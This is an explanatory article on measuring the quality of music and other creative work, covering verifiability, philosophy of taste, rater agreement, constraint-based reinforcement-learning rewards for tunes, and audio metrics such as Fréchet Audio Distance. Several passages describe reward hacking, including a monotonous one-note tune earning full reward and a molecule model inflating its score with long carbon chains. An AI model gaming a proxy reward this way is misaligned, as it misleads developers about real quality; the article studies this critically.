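# Measuring the quality of open-ended creative work such as music composition, and why such work resists verification

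## Why a piece of music has no answer key

Measuring the quality of creative work means scoring or ranking songs, stories or poems. Competition juries, music examiners and critics have long done this. It also became a technical problem once computers began to compose and write. Developers want to know whether this year's system writes better than last year's, and the training method behind much recent progress in mathematics and programming requires an automatic grade for every attempt a model makes.

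Researchers have studied computer-generated music since the mid-twentieth century, but *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) concludes that studies evaluate their systems too inconsistently for anyone to compare the results. This casts doubt on whether the field is making progress.

### A sum, a program and a tune

Suppose someone asks a computer to add 4,817 and 2,996, to write a program that sorts a list of names and passes a set of tests, and to compose a sixteen-bar tune in D minor in 6/8 time, which has six quavers (eighth notes) to the bar.

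If a calculator shows that a sum comes to 7,813, every other answer is wrong. A tester can check a sorting program by giving it lists whose sorted order is already known and comparing the results. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, counts calculations and code among the tasks that are easier to check than to produce, along with mathematical proofs, which a program called Lean can check. Yang adds that tests verify larger software only "to an extent". A sorting program can pass twenty tests and then fail on a name with an accent, in which case the tester can add a test for accented names.

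Some requirements for the tune are just as easy to check. A short program can count the bars, add up the note lengths in each and confirm that the notes belong to D minor, and programs can also check much subtler musical rules. But a file of ninety-six even quavers running up and down the D minor scale passes the first three checks, and few people would call it a good tune. A check for monotony would reject that file but still pass other dull ones. Nobody can write down the check that is missing for the tune, whereas everybody knows what a missing test for the sorting program should look for.

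A *ground truth* is an answer or label that people accept as correct and score outputs against, such as 7,813 or a correctly sorted list. A *verifier* is a procedure, usually a program, that checks whether an output meets a stated requirement. A *proxy* is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters, as when a record label counts a song's plays to find out how good the song is. The bar-counting program is a sound verifier of length, but it becomes a bad proxy when someone treats a pass as a sign of quality.

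A task can have many right answers and still be easy to verify. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, separates "easy to verify" from "has a definite answer". Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must fit specific constraints has no single correct version, but a checker can quickly tell whether a given poem fits them. *Benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong forum post, similarly calls a task fuzzy either because its goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. The tune's bar count and key can be checked like the poem's constraints, but "make it good" has an unclear goal that laboratory tests can't clarify.

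The Joint Conference on AI Music Creativity's *AI Music Generation Challenge 2020* set almost exactly this task. It asked for systems that could write double jigs, Irish dance tunes in 6/8, in the style of the 365 in a collection that Francis O'Neill published in 1907. Four experts in Irish traditional music were to judge the results. Each tune first had to pass four checks, for plagiarism, rhythm, pitch range, and mode and accidentals. Tunes that passed got marks from 1 to 5 on melody, structure, playability, memorability and interest. As an example of the scoring, the organisers published one judge's sheets for ten tunes by folk-rnn, a neural network that writes folk music. All ten tunes passed the four checks, but their marks for melody ranged from 1 to 4, and the judge wrote "What a mess!" about one of them, complaining that it sounded like random notes.

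### Which properties the tune lacks

In a July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argued that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable, and a piece of music meets some of them better than others.

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are. Two competent musicians can hear the same sixteen bars, one finding them haunting and the other dull, and no further fact about the notes obliges either to give way. This fails in principle.
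- Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution. At a brisk two beats to the bar and 120 beats a minute, sixteen bars last sixteen seconds, so one hearing of the tune comes close. An opera or a novel takes hours. The obstacle is only time.
- Scalable to verify: many solutions at once. A person hears one tune at a time. The jig contest required 10,000 tunes from each system and drew five at random for the judges' first round; playing all 10,000 once would take about 44 hours. More listeners would solve this, at a price.
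- Low noise: the check tracks the quality of the solution closely. Tired ears and bad loudspeakers add errors that repeated hearings average away. A lasting difference of taste is another matter, since the average of a listener who loves a tune and one who hates it describes neither.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions by goodness. Here the tune does better than the sum, whose answers are merely right or wrong. Any one listener can put ten tunes in order. The orders of different listeners conflict.

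More money makes checking faster, allows more of it, and reduces some of the noise. But it cannot create the agreement described in the first property. Without that agreement, there is no quality for a low-noise check to track and no common ranking to reward.

Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, with an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good set of test cases for a program. Nobody can prepare for judging a tune this way. If an admired jig were the key, an equally good jig could differ from it almost everywhere, while a copy with one ugly wrong note would match it almost perfectly. Lerch and colleagues note that damage to a signal is easiest to estimate when an identical, undamaged recording is available for comparison. The original recording of a song can therefore serve as a kind of key for measuring the damage in a compressed copy,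 but a new composition has no original to compare it with.

### Why training depends on the check

The lack of an answer key matters most for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earned it a high score, called a *reward*. In Toner's description of how developers apply this to language models, the model gets a problem, writes out a chain of reasoning and arrives at an answer. Training then makes similar reasoning more likely if the answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong, and the cycle repeats. When a program grades the answers, computing power is the main limit on the number of attempts. When people grade them, the limit is how many graders the developer can pay and how long they take, and graders for harder tasks are scarcer.

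A verifier also helps after training, because a system can try a problem many times and keep the best result. Toner's example is OpenAI's o3, which made 1,024 attempts at each problem in a puzzle benchmark before submitting an answer. A composing program could easily write 1,024 sixteen-bar tunes, but with no verifier, a person would have to listen for four and a half hours to choose one.

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* argues that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. Composing meets the first two conditions but lacks an automated reward. For tasks like this, Karpathy writes, developers must have the model imitate existing work or hope that skill carries over from other tasks, and he names creative tasks among those that lag.

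Models can lag at creative work and still get better at it. Toner reports that training on mathematics and code has improved models at some other tasks, though nobody can predict how far the effect reaches. Developers can also have a second language model grade the work, but there is no guarantee that its grades reflect what they care about. This is a serious concern in training, which raises whatever the reward measures. If the reward is only a proxy for quality, a model may learn to raise it without improving the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

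The difficulty is milder for people who only want to follow progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another LessWrong post, suggests that most opinions about models' abilities on hard-to-verify tasks rest on daily use because good tests for them are hard to build.

### Hume, Kant and Sibley on taste

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume observes that people believe all tastes are equal only when the works compared are of similar merit. The argument that nothing can settle a disagreement of taste is that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about one object are all correct. But anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem absurd. How much judges agree therefore depends heavily on which works they compare, and a panel that is unanimous about Milton and Ogilby may split over two decent jigs. Some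 writers on AI go further and hold that a task looks unverifiable only while the attempts at it are poor.

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, fine perception, practice in the art, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Whether a particular critic has these qualities is, for Hume, a question of fact. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine that everyone expects to be excellent. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The others laugh at both men until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

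This comes close to a method of measurement in which researchers select judges for their qualifications and pool their verdicts. The story of the key in the cask suggests testing the judges too, for instance by putting a wrong note in a score to see who hears it. But Hume thinks even faultless judges will be divided by temperament and the customs of their age or country. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between these preferences. A researcher who follows Hume has to say whose taste a score represents, because one average over all ages and countries would hide disagreements in which nobody is mistaken.

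In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant argues that no panel's verdict can prove that something is beautiful. Someone who calls a flower beautiful, unlike someone who merely enjoys its smell, claims that everyone should agree, but no proof can make them agree. If a poem leaves a reader cold, hearing a hundred people praise it may make him doubt his taste. But neither their praise nor a critic's demonstration that the poem obeys all the accepted rules can convince him that he is wrong, just as a list of excellent ingredients cannot convince a diner that a dish is delicious before he has tried it. Kant cites Hume's remark that critics reason more plausibly than cooks, but answers that critics cannot prove their judgements by argument either.

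On Kant's account, a vote count is a fact about the voters. He treats "All tulips are beautiful" as a generalisation from many judgements, not as a judgement of taste, and the same applies to the finding that listeners preferred one system's tunes sixty times in a hundred. Hume's jury comes close to supplying a ground truth, while Kant's argument only gives a dissenter a reason to listen again. His argument also implies that judges should hear the work for themselves and decide before they learn what others thought. Questionnaires should separate "Do you like it?" from "Is it good?", since only a judgement that the work is good demands other people's agreement.

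In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Frank Sibley (1959) argues that no list of rules, however long, could replace the judges. He separates features that anyone with normal eyes and ears can point out, such as the inversion of a fugue's theme, from qualities that take some taste to notice, such as grace, balance or delicacy. The qualities depend on the features, as when a drawing is delicate because of its pale shades and curving lines, but no set of such features guarantees the quality. A vase described as pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled may be delicate or merely insipid. By contrast, given enough evidence that a person follows instructions, masters facts and solves chess problems, nobody can sensibly deny that the person is intelligent. The same feature can even contribute to opposite aesthetic qualities, as when regular metre and rhyme give one poem its power and make another monotonous.

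Sibley does accept rules that exclude a description. A painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish, and likewise a slow tune on one soft note cannot be boisterous. Automatic checks can therefore rule out some descriptions, but no number of passed checks can establish that a tune is graceful. Sibley also imagines a man without taste who generalises from examples and is often right. A slight change in an object could make his judgement wrong without his knowing. A statistical model that predicts listeners' scores from the notes has much the same weakness, because it is dependable only while new tunes resemble the ones it was built from.

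Sibley denies only that there is a guarantee, so a predictor could still be right nine times in ten. He also expressly sets aside the step from judging a work "graceful" to judging it "good".

### Craft, originality and pleasure

People disagree about tunes partly because they use "good" to mean different things. They may mean that a piece is well made, that it is new, or that they enjoyed it. In their survey, Lerch and colleagues find that researchers most often reduce aesthetic quality to how much a listener likes a piece or how interesting it is, and they recommend distinguishing several responses. An aesthetic response concerns the beauty, elegance or coherence that a piece has by the standards of its style. A hedonic response is liking or disliking, and an affective one is a change of emotion or mood. Originality also has several parts. A system should not copy its training data, its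 outputs should vary, and many researchers also want it to be creative, a word with no agreed definition. Inexperienced listeners may also confuse how good a recording sounds with how good the piece is.

A piece of music can be good in one of these senses and bad in another. A near copy of a famous jig is excellently crafted and dancers enjoy it, but it has almost no originality, and the jig contest would reject it at the plagiarism check. A student exercise may be original and correct in every bar, yet give no one any pleasure.

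Even one judge's marks can put the same tunes in different orders. Here are four of the ten tunes on the contest's sample sheets.

| Tune | Melody | Structure | Playability | Memorability | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94610 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 541171 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 36839 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 43480 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Tune 541171 scores higher than 94610 on playability but lower on memorability and interest. Tune 43480 scores higher than 36839 on structure but lower on interest. One person gave all the marks, so these splits cannot come from differences between judges. A single overall score requires weighting the criteria, and the weights can determine which tune wins. Tune 541171 leads 94610 by 9 to 8 on structure and playability combined, but trails by 4 to 6 on memorability and interest. The form awards no marks for originality. Plagiarism disqualifies a tune,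 but the marks for melody and structure rise with its likeness to O'Neill's collection, so a bold departure from the style would lower its marks.

### Ratings, comparisons and agreement

Once researchers have decided which quality to measure, they can collect judgements in two main ways. In a *rating*, a judge gives each work a number, as on the jig sheets. A hundred tunes need only a hundred ratings from each judge, and ratings can show that every tune in a set is bad. But one judge's 4 may be another's 3, and a judge who starts out generous may turn strict after an hour. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge hears two works and picks the better. This avoids a drifting scale, and it fits Hume's view that only comparison teaches people how much praise or blame a work deserves. But the better of two works may still be dreadful, and a hundred tunes make 4,950 different pairs, so researchers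 usually test only a sample of them.

With either method, they need to know whether the verdicts reflect anything beyond the individual judge. *Inter-rater agreement* is how far independent judges give the same verdict, beyond what chance would produce. The usual statistic for two judges is kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, recount in their review of such measures. Its formula is

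kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges sort 100 tunes into good and bad. Both call 35 tunes good and both call 35 bad, so they agree on 70. Of the other 30, each judge calls a different 15 good, so each calls 50 tunes good in total. If they had decided by tossing coins, they would on average have agreed on 50 tunes, 25 good and 25 bad. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved. Here it is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A kappa of 0.4 is commonly labeled "fair", but that label is a convention.

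The correction matters most when nearly all verdicts are the same. If two judges each call 90 of the 100 tunes bad, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, and if they agree on exactly 82, their kappa is zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026) reports an extreme case from health care, in which eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97 percent of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.027. This doesn't mean that the raters were careless, because a few exceptions determine kappa when almost every answer is the same. A researcher should therefore look at the raw counts as well.

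A low kappa for music can come from inattentive judges, a vague question or real differences of taste, among other causes. Playing the same tunes to the same judges a month later helps to tell these apart. If judges contradict their earlier verdicts, their ratings are noisy, and more hearings will reduce the noise. If they repeat their verdicts but still disagree with one another, they have different tastes, which more hearings won't change. A high kappa can also mislead, because two judges who both mark down poor-sounding recordings will agree closely, even though their ratings may have nothing to do with the tunes.

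## Musical rules a program can check

A client who commissions a tune may specify its key, metre, length and range, and a program can check most such requirements from the notes. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) built a test from these requirements and then trained a model using the same checks. Their test, MusicConstraintBench, has 2,180 requests for short, unaccompanied tunes, each with one to four constraints of eight kinds. Their training method, MusicRLVR, rewards a model according to how many of the constraints its tune meets. The checks are objective, fast and need little computation to repeat, which fits Wei's properties of verifiable tasks. It is harder to establish whether a model that learns to pass them also learns to write better music.

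### Tunes as text

The models write their tunes in ABC notation, a way of typing music with ordinary letters and numbers. Its inventor, Chris Walshaw, in *about abc notation* (2026), dates it to the end of 1993 and counts around 800,000 ABC tunes on 150 websites, most of them folk music. Here are two bars in D minor:

```
X:1
T:Example
M:6/8
L:1/8
K:Dmin
D2 F A2 F | G2 E D3 |
```

The first five lines give a reference number, a title, the metre, the basic note length (here a quaver) and the key. In the last line, capital letters stand for notes in the octave starting at middle C, and lower-case letters would stand for the octave above. A digit after a note multiplies its length, so D2 lasts two quavers, and a vertical line ends the bar. Both bars add up to six quavers, as 6/8 requires.

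### Eight constraints and their checks

A program first reads the text with music21, a software library for analysing scores, which turns it into a list of notes with pitches and lengths. A validation gate then rejects anything music21 cannot read, as well as any tune that contains chords or repeat signs, has fewer than eight notes, or has fewer than four bars. Tunes that pass go through a separate check for each constraint in the request.

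| Constraint | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Key | D minor | The key line matches, and the notes fit D minor or F major |
| Metre | 6/8 | The metre line matches, and every bar adds up to six quavers |
| Length | 16 bars | There are 16 bars, and the first and last are full |
| Range | G3 to A5 | Every note lies within these two octaves and a tone |
| Last note | E | The tune ends on an E in any octave |
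| Rhythm | Only quavers and crotchets (quarter notes) | Every note has an allowed length, and there are no rests |
| Leap | At most a perfect fifth | No two neighbouring notes are more than seven semitones apart |
| Form | AABA | Of four four-bar blocks, the first, second and fourth are identical and the third differs |

Liu and Tang tested the checks on 32 scores whose properties they had fixed in advance, and every verdict was correct. They also took a tune that met six constraints and broke the constraints one at a time. Each time, only the verdict on the broken constraint changed.

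Key is the exception, because a program can't determine it by counting alone. D minor and F major use the same seven notes and differ in which one sounds like home, so checking a tune against the scale can't tell them apart. The key line doesn't establish the key either, since a model can write "Dmin" above any music. The standard analysis therefore adds up how much of the tune each of the twelve notes takes up and picks the key whose typical profile matches best. When Liu and Tang ran it on 400 real Irish tunes, it matched the labeled key for only 75 percent of them.

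Agreement between the label and the analysis rose to 89 percent when Liu and Tang also accepted the relative key, the major or minor key that shares the same notes. Their compromise requires the right label and an analysis that gives either the requested key or its relative, so a tune labelled D minor can pass even if the analysis gives F major. There is no third source to settle the remaining disagreements, which they suggest may come from very short tunes, heavy use of notes outside the key, and modal tunes, whose scales are neither major nor minor.

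### The reward

A tune that fails the gate earns a reward of 0. Any other tune earns

reward = 0.7 × (average score on the requested constraints) + 0.3 × (1 if it meets them all, otherwise 0)

For most constraints the score is 1 or 0. With four constraints, a tune that meets two earns 0.7 × 2/4, or 0.35, and a tune that meets three earns 0.525. Meeting the fourth raises the average to 1 and adds the bonus, for a total of 1. The last constraint met therefore adds 0.475, compared with 0.175 for each of the others.

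Form is the only constraint with partial credit of its own. Of its score, 0.7 depends on how many bars match where the form requires repetition, and 0.3 on whether the A and B blocks differ. If a model answers a request for AABA with four identical blocks, it fails the check but still scores 0.7 for form. The gate prevents an easier trick, in which a model earns credit for key and range by writing a few notes that don't form a tune.

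### Learning from groups of tunes

MusicRLVR trains the model with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes eight tunes for each request, and the program scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in tunes that scored above the group's average, and less likely to repeat those from tunes that scored below it. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

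The method learns only from differences within a group. Suppose a request has four constraints, and four of the eight tunes meet two of them while the other four meet three. Their rewards are 0.35 and 0.525, the average is 0.4375, and training favours the four tunes with the higher reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight would earn 0, so none would beat the average and the model would learn nothing from the group. The model also learns nothing when all eight tunes meet every constraint.

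Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of such a wasted group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a group has G attempts, it is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The untrained model in Liu and Tang's main experiment met about 2 percent of requests with three constraints. At that rate, 85 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The problem gets worse when requests vary in difficulty, because a model may always fail some and always pass others. In a training run on school mathematics with groups of four, Nie and colleagues found that 69 percent of groups were useless, compared with the 32 percent expected from the average success rate alone. Increasing the group size from four attempts to eight raised the trained model's test accuracy from 28.4 to 81.7 percent.

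Liu and Tang kept the group size fixed and gave partial credit instead. Over the first 50 updates, this cut the share of wasted groups from 55 to 31 percent. In the last 50, the share was 82 percent with either reward, mostly because every member of a group succeeded.

### What the training achieved

Existing models did well with one constraint and badly with several. Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, met 63 percent of requests with one constraint but only 4.4 percent of those with four. If it had met each of four constraints independently at the 63 percent rate, it would have met all four in about 16 percent of requests, although the longer requests also contain a different mix of constraints. Llama usually wrote readable music. On 300 requests with mixed numbers of constraints, 97 percent of its tunes passed the gate, but only 38 percent did everything the request asked. In one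 tune in 3/4, it filled only half of every bar. Liu and Tang did not test the leading commercial systems, so these figures don't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, for 300 updates on computer-generated requests with up to three constraints, using no human verdicts or example tunes. On the mixed set, its success rate rose from 16 percent to about 80. (The abstract gives 79.7 percent, but the detailed results give 80.7, or 242 of the 300 requests, and list 79.7 for the run with an all-or-nothing reward.) A version first trained to imitate 12,890 Irish tunes reached only 57.7 percent.

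When the untrained model wrote 64 tunes for each request and the program looked for one that passed, the success rate was 63.7 percent. Combining training with selection worked best, with the trained model reaching 89.7 percent in eight attempts.

The mixed set is a lenient test because 201 of its 300 requests appear word for word in the training data. A model could learn one passing tune for each familiar request, even though there is no answer to memorise. Other parts of the benchmark guard against this. Liu and Tang kept four pairs of constraints apart throughout training: key with rhythm, metre with leap, last note with form, and length with range. On requests that included one of these pairs, the trained model succeeded 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for familiar combinations and 19.5 percent for the best untrained model. On requests with five, six and seven constraints,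 it succeeded 23, 16 and 9 percent of the time, while its untrained version met one of those 900 requests.

The skill depends partly on wording. When Liu and Tang rephrased 400 requests without changing their meaning, the success rate fell from 90 to 78 percent. Translating the mixed set into Chinese lowered it from 81 to 55 percent.

They also removed or altered parts of the reward and retrained the model each time. The full version met 58 percent of all 2,180 requests. Giving partial credit to tunes that fail the gate lowered this to 53.4 percent, and dropping the bonus lowered it to 55.3. With only the all-or-nothing part, the model reached 54.5 percent, so partial credit was useful but not essential. They trained each variant only once, though, and the results do not follow a clear trend. For example, a bonus weight of 0.5 did worse than both 0.3 and 1. When Liu and Tang tested another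 trained model twice under identical settings, it scored 66.3 percent on the mixed set the first time and 70.3 percent the second. Differences of three or four points between single training runs are therefore weak evidence about which part of the reward matters.

### Full marks for one repeated note

One request in the benchmark asks for a tune in 3/4, exactly eight bars long, that ends on E and uses only quavers and crotchets. This tune meets it:

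```
X:1
T:Dull
M:3/4
L:1/8
K:Emin
E2 E2 E2 | E2 E2 E2 | E2 E2 E2 | E2 E2 E2 |
E2 E2 E2 | E2 E2 E2 | E2 E2 E2 | E2 E2 E2 |
```

The tune consists of 24 crotchets, all on E. It gets the full reward of 1 because it has enough notes and bars to pass the gate, every bar adds up, and the last note is E. Requiring an AABA form would rule out this tune, but sixteen bars of E with one different note in the third block would pass. The answer that Liu and Tang print as a worked example is only slightly more varied. It repeats the same three bars and stops after eight bars, partway through the third round.

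Their experiments include no listening test, and no musician rated the tunes. The closest thing to a measure of quality is a set of counts in the appendices that show how varied the tunes are. The table compares some of these counts with those for a sample of about 300 real Irish tunes.

| Source of tunes | Requests fully met | Tunes with three pitches or fewer | Distinct bars among the first eight | Tunes that mostly repeat the previous note |
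|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish tunes | – | 0% | 83% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.7% | 3.0% | 61% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.8% | 28.9% | 45% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 58.0% | 22.9% | 38% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.4% | 24.2% | 46% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 53.0% | 28.1% | 51% | 52.0% |

Training made Qwen3-4B more than eight times as likely to meet a request, but almost a quarter of its tunes still used three pitches or fewer. Llama met far fewer requests but wrote more varied tunes. The larger Qwen3-8B also learned to comply, but more than half of its tunes consisted mainly of repeated notes. About a third of the requests call for a repeating form, which lowers the count of distinct bars. But even where no form was required, Qwen3-4B's share of distinct bars was 41 percent after training, compared with 53 percent before. A varied tune isn't necessarily a good one,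 since random notes would do well on most of these counts. Still, the counts show that compliance can improve greatly while tunes remain monotonous.

A low score doesn't prove that the music is bad. ChatMusician, a model that specialises in music, met only 16 percent of the mixed requests. When asked for a form, it usually wrote repeat signs, as folk musicians do, but the instructions forbade them, so the gate rejected them.

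### Rules chosen to please

Liu and Tang's constraints describe what a client asked for. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) had earlier tried rules meant to describe pleasant melodies, and they did ask listeners for their opinions. They started with a network that had learned to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. Using rules based on a textbook, they rewarded it for staying in key, starting on the home note, resolving leaps and repeating short motifs, and penalised it for repeating one note too often. The reward also favoured notes to which the network had originally given a high probability.

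Before this training, 63 percent of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated run, and afterwards almost none did. In 192 comparisons, online workers rated melodies from all three rule-trained versions above those from the original network. Rules can therefore improve music, at least from a low starting point. Jaques and colleagues describe the original melodies as usually dull and sometimes discordant, and concede that the improved ones do not approach the work of human composers. Listeners never heard a version trained on the rules alone, so the test can't separate the effect of the rules from what the network had learned from songs.

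The researchers call their rules an incomplete measure of success. The model improved most where the reward was largest. It lost 100 points for each excessive repetition but gained only 3 for a melody with a single highest note, and in one version the share of such melodies fell from 65 to 56 percent. In a companion experiment with molecules, the model engaged in reward hacking, raising its score by writing long chains of carbon atoms until the researchers added a penalty.

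### A second notation

Spanio, Torabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?*, found that technical correctness and musical likeness can move in opposite directions. LilyPond is a richer text format than ABC and closer to computer code, and a program must compile it before anyone can see or hear the score. In their benchmark, LilyBench, they gave four models 200 prompts and measured how often the output compiled. They also used a neural network that turns each score into a list of numbers to measure how much the output differed from real Baroque scores.

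| Examples in the prompt | Output that compiled | Distance from Baroque scores (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49–79% | 0.89–1.14 |
| Three from the Baroque collection | 20–45% | 0.70–0.74 |
| Three hand-written, in A minor | 97–100% | 1.75–1.98 |

Real examples in the prompt made the output more like Baroque music but less likely to compile. Hand-written examples had the opposite effects, and nearly all of the output compiled. A developer who looked only at the compile rate would have chosen the prompt whose output was least like Baroque music, although closeness to Baroque scores is only a proxy for quality.

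Spanio and colleagues also asked the models to count the bars in existing scores. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they gave the exact count at most 3 percent of the time and were typically off by 37 to 56 bars. A short program was far better than these models at checking even a requirement as simple as length.

### When meeting the brief is the job

There is still a good case for measuring compliance, because some uses require a score to meet a specification. Liu and Tang give music education, game audio and accessibility tools as examples. A beginner's exercise has to stay within the notes the pupil has learned, and a singer can't perform even a beautiful song if its top note is out of reach. Composers have long worked to such briefs, and those who ignore them risk losing commissions. In the jig contest, entries were likewise checked for rhythm, range and mode before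 the judges gave any marks. On this view, a program should check the requirements it can settle, and people should judge the tunes that pass. Liu and Tang claim no more than this, and they say the most likely misuse of their work is treating a compliance score as a measure of quality.

The case for checkable rules is strongest in editing. In *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition*, Fernandes, Briot and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make requested changes to an ABC tune, such as changing its key, adding chords or rewriting certain bars. Over 1,750 attempts, the share of answers readable enough to check rose from 29 to 99 percent, and the average compliance of those answers rose from 0.72 to 0.98. The paper notes that these results do not establish that the music is better.

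How much a program can check depends on the edit. Moving a tune to another key has a right answer, so the program can check nearly all of it. When the model adds chords to a melody, the program can confirm that the melody hasn't changed, but a person still has to listen to judge whether the chords suit it.

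## Automatic scores for generated audio

A program can count the bars of a tune only if it has the notes. Systems such as Suno and MusicGen turn a written prompt straight into a recording, which contains no bar lines or note names. To score recordings without listeners, researchers have mostly either measured how closely a system's output resembles existing music or trained a program to predict the ratings that people would give.

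### Fréchet Audio Distance

The usual measure of resemblance is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, designed it to judge software that cleans up bad music recordings. FAD needs only a collection of good recordings, which can be of other pieces, whereas most older measures needed the studio original of every clip. Generated music has no originals, and Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, give this as one reason FAD became the default score for it. FAD also takes little compute.

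The calculation has three steps:

1. Embed the clips. A neural network turns each clip into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar sounds get similar lists. Kilgour and colleagues used VGGish, a network that had learned to classify the sounds in YouTube videos. It gives 128 numbers for each second of audio.
2. Fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, to each set. The reference clips form one cloud of points and the generated clips another. A Gaussian describes a cloud by its mean, which is its centre, and its covariance, which is how far it spreads in each direction.
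3. Compute the distance between the two Gaussians.

The formula is

FAD = |μg − μr|² + tr(Σg + Σr − 2(ΣgΣr)^½)

where μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix, g and r stand for generated and reference, and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If each embedding were a single number, the formula would shrink to

FAD = (difference in means)² + (difference in spreads)²

with spread measured as the standard deviation. Suppose the number describes how bright a clip sounds, and the reference set has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A system whose clips have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1 scores 0.5², or 0.25. Another system has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.4, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. Lower is better, so the second system loses, even though its average clip is exactly as bright as the reference. Its clips are too much alike. A listener who heard one clip from each system would never notice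 this.

FAD measures resemblance to the reference set, so a system can get the best possible score, 0, by copying that set. A set of excellent jigs would score badly against a reference set of rock songs. The Gaussian also loses information. If half of a system's clips sat at −1 and half at +1, their mean would be 0 and their spread 1, the same as the reference set's. The system would score 0 even though none of its clips were near the middle, where the reference music is most common.

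Small samples also inflate the score. Suppose a system draws ten clips at random from the same distribution as the reference. Their mean will differ slightly from 0, and the squared difference averages 1/10, so this term alone would give a perfect system a score of about 0.1. These errors add up across the 128 numbers in each embedding. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that sample size can worsen a system's FAD score, and that scores from different papers are not comparable if they used different networks or reference sets. A newer measure, the Kernel Audio Distance, removes the sample-size bias and does not assume a Gaussian distribution, but its estimates from small samples are still noisy.

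Kilgour and colleagues tested FAD by adding noise, pops, echoes and other distortions to music clips. Raters heard two damaged versions of the same five seconds and chose the one that sounded more like a studio recording. FAD had a correlation of 0.52 with their judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, compared with 0.39 for the best older measure. Both versions always contained the same music, so the experiment provided no evidence about whether FAD gives better scores to better compositions.

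### MusicPrefs

In March 2025, Huang, Novack and colleagues tested FAD on generated music in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*. They gave the same prompts for instrumental music to seven freely available systems and paid nine annotators to compare the results. The dataset, MusicPrefs, has 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each of the 21 possible pairs of systems. For each pair of clips, annotators judged which had higher fidelity (clearer sound) and which was more musical, with ties allowed. They didn't see the prompts, so they couldn't reward a clip for following instructions.

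Huang and colleagues dropped the ties and used the remaining votes to estimate a *Bradley–Terry rating* for each system. Any two systems' ratings predict how often each would beat the other. The table compares the listeners' ranking with the rankings by standard FAD and by MAD, the researchers' new measure.

| System | Listeners | FAD | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen Large | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| MusicGen Medium | 2 | 5 | 3 |
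| MusicGen Small | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| MusicLDM | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Riffusion | 7 | 7 | 7 |

FAD puts 12 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order as the listeners and 9 in the opposite order. Random guessing would get 10.5 right on average. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is the difference between the two counts divided by the total number of pairs, here 3/21 or 0.14. MAD gets 17 pairs right and 4 wrong, for a τ of 0.62.

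MAD, the MAUVE Audio Divergence, changes two parts of the calculation. It uses embeddings from MERT, a network trained on unlabeled music. Instead of fitting a Gaussian, it clusters all the embeddings and compares the share of each set that falls into each cluster. It still measures resemblance, so copying the reference set would again give the best score.

Huang and colleagues chose this combination using artificial tests before they tried it on human votes. In the most revealing test, they took music stored as notes, moved a growing share of the notes by up to six semitones and a fifth of a second, and played every version through the same synthesiser, so the music got worse but the sound stayed clean. A useful measure should worsen as more notes move, but standard FAD mostly improved, with a τ of −0.69, compared with 0.89 for MAD. The reference set for these scores was a collection of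 pop recordings. When the reference was instead the unscrambled versions of the same music, FAD could detect the wrong notes and put the sets in almost perfect order.

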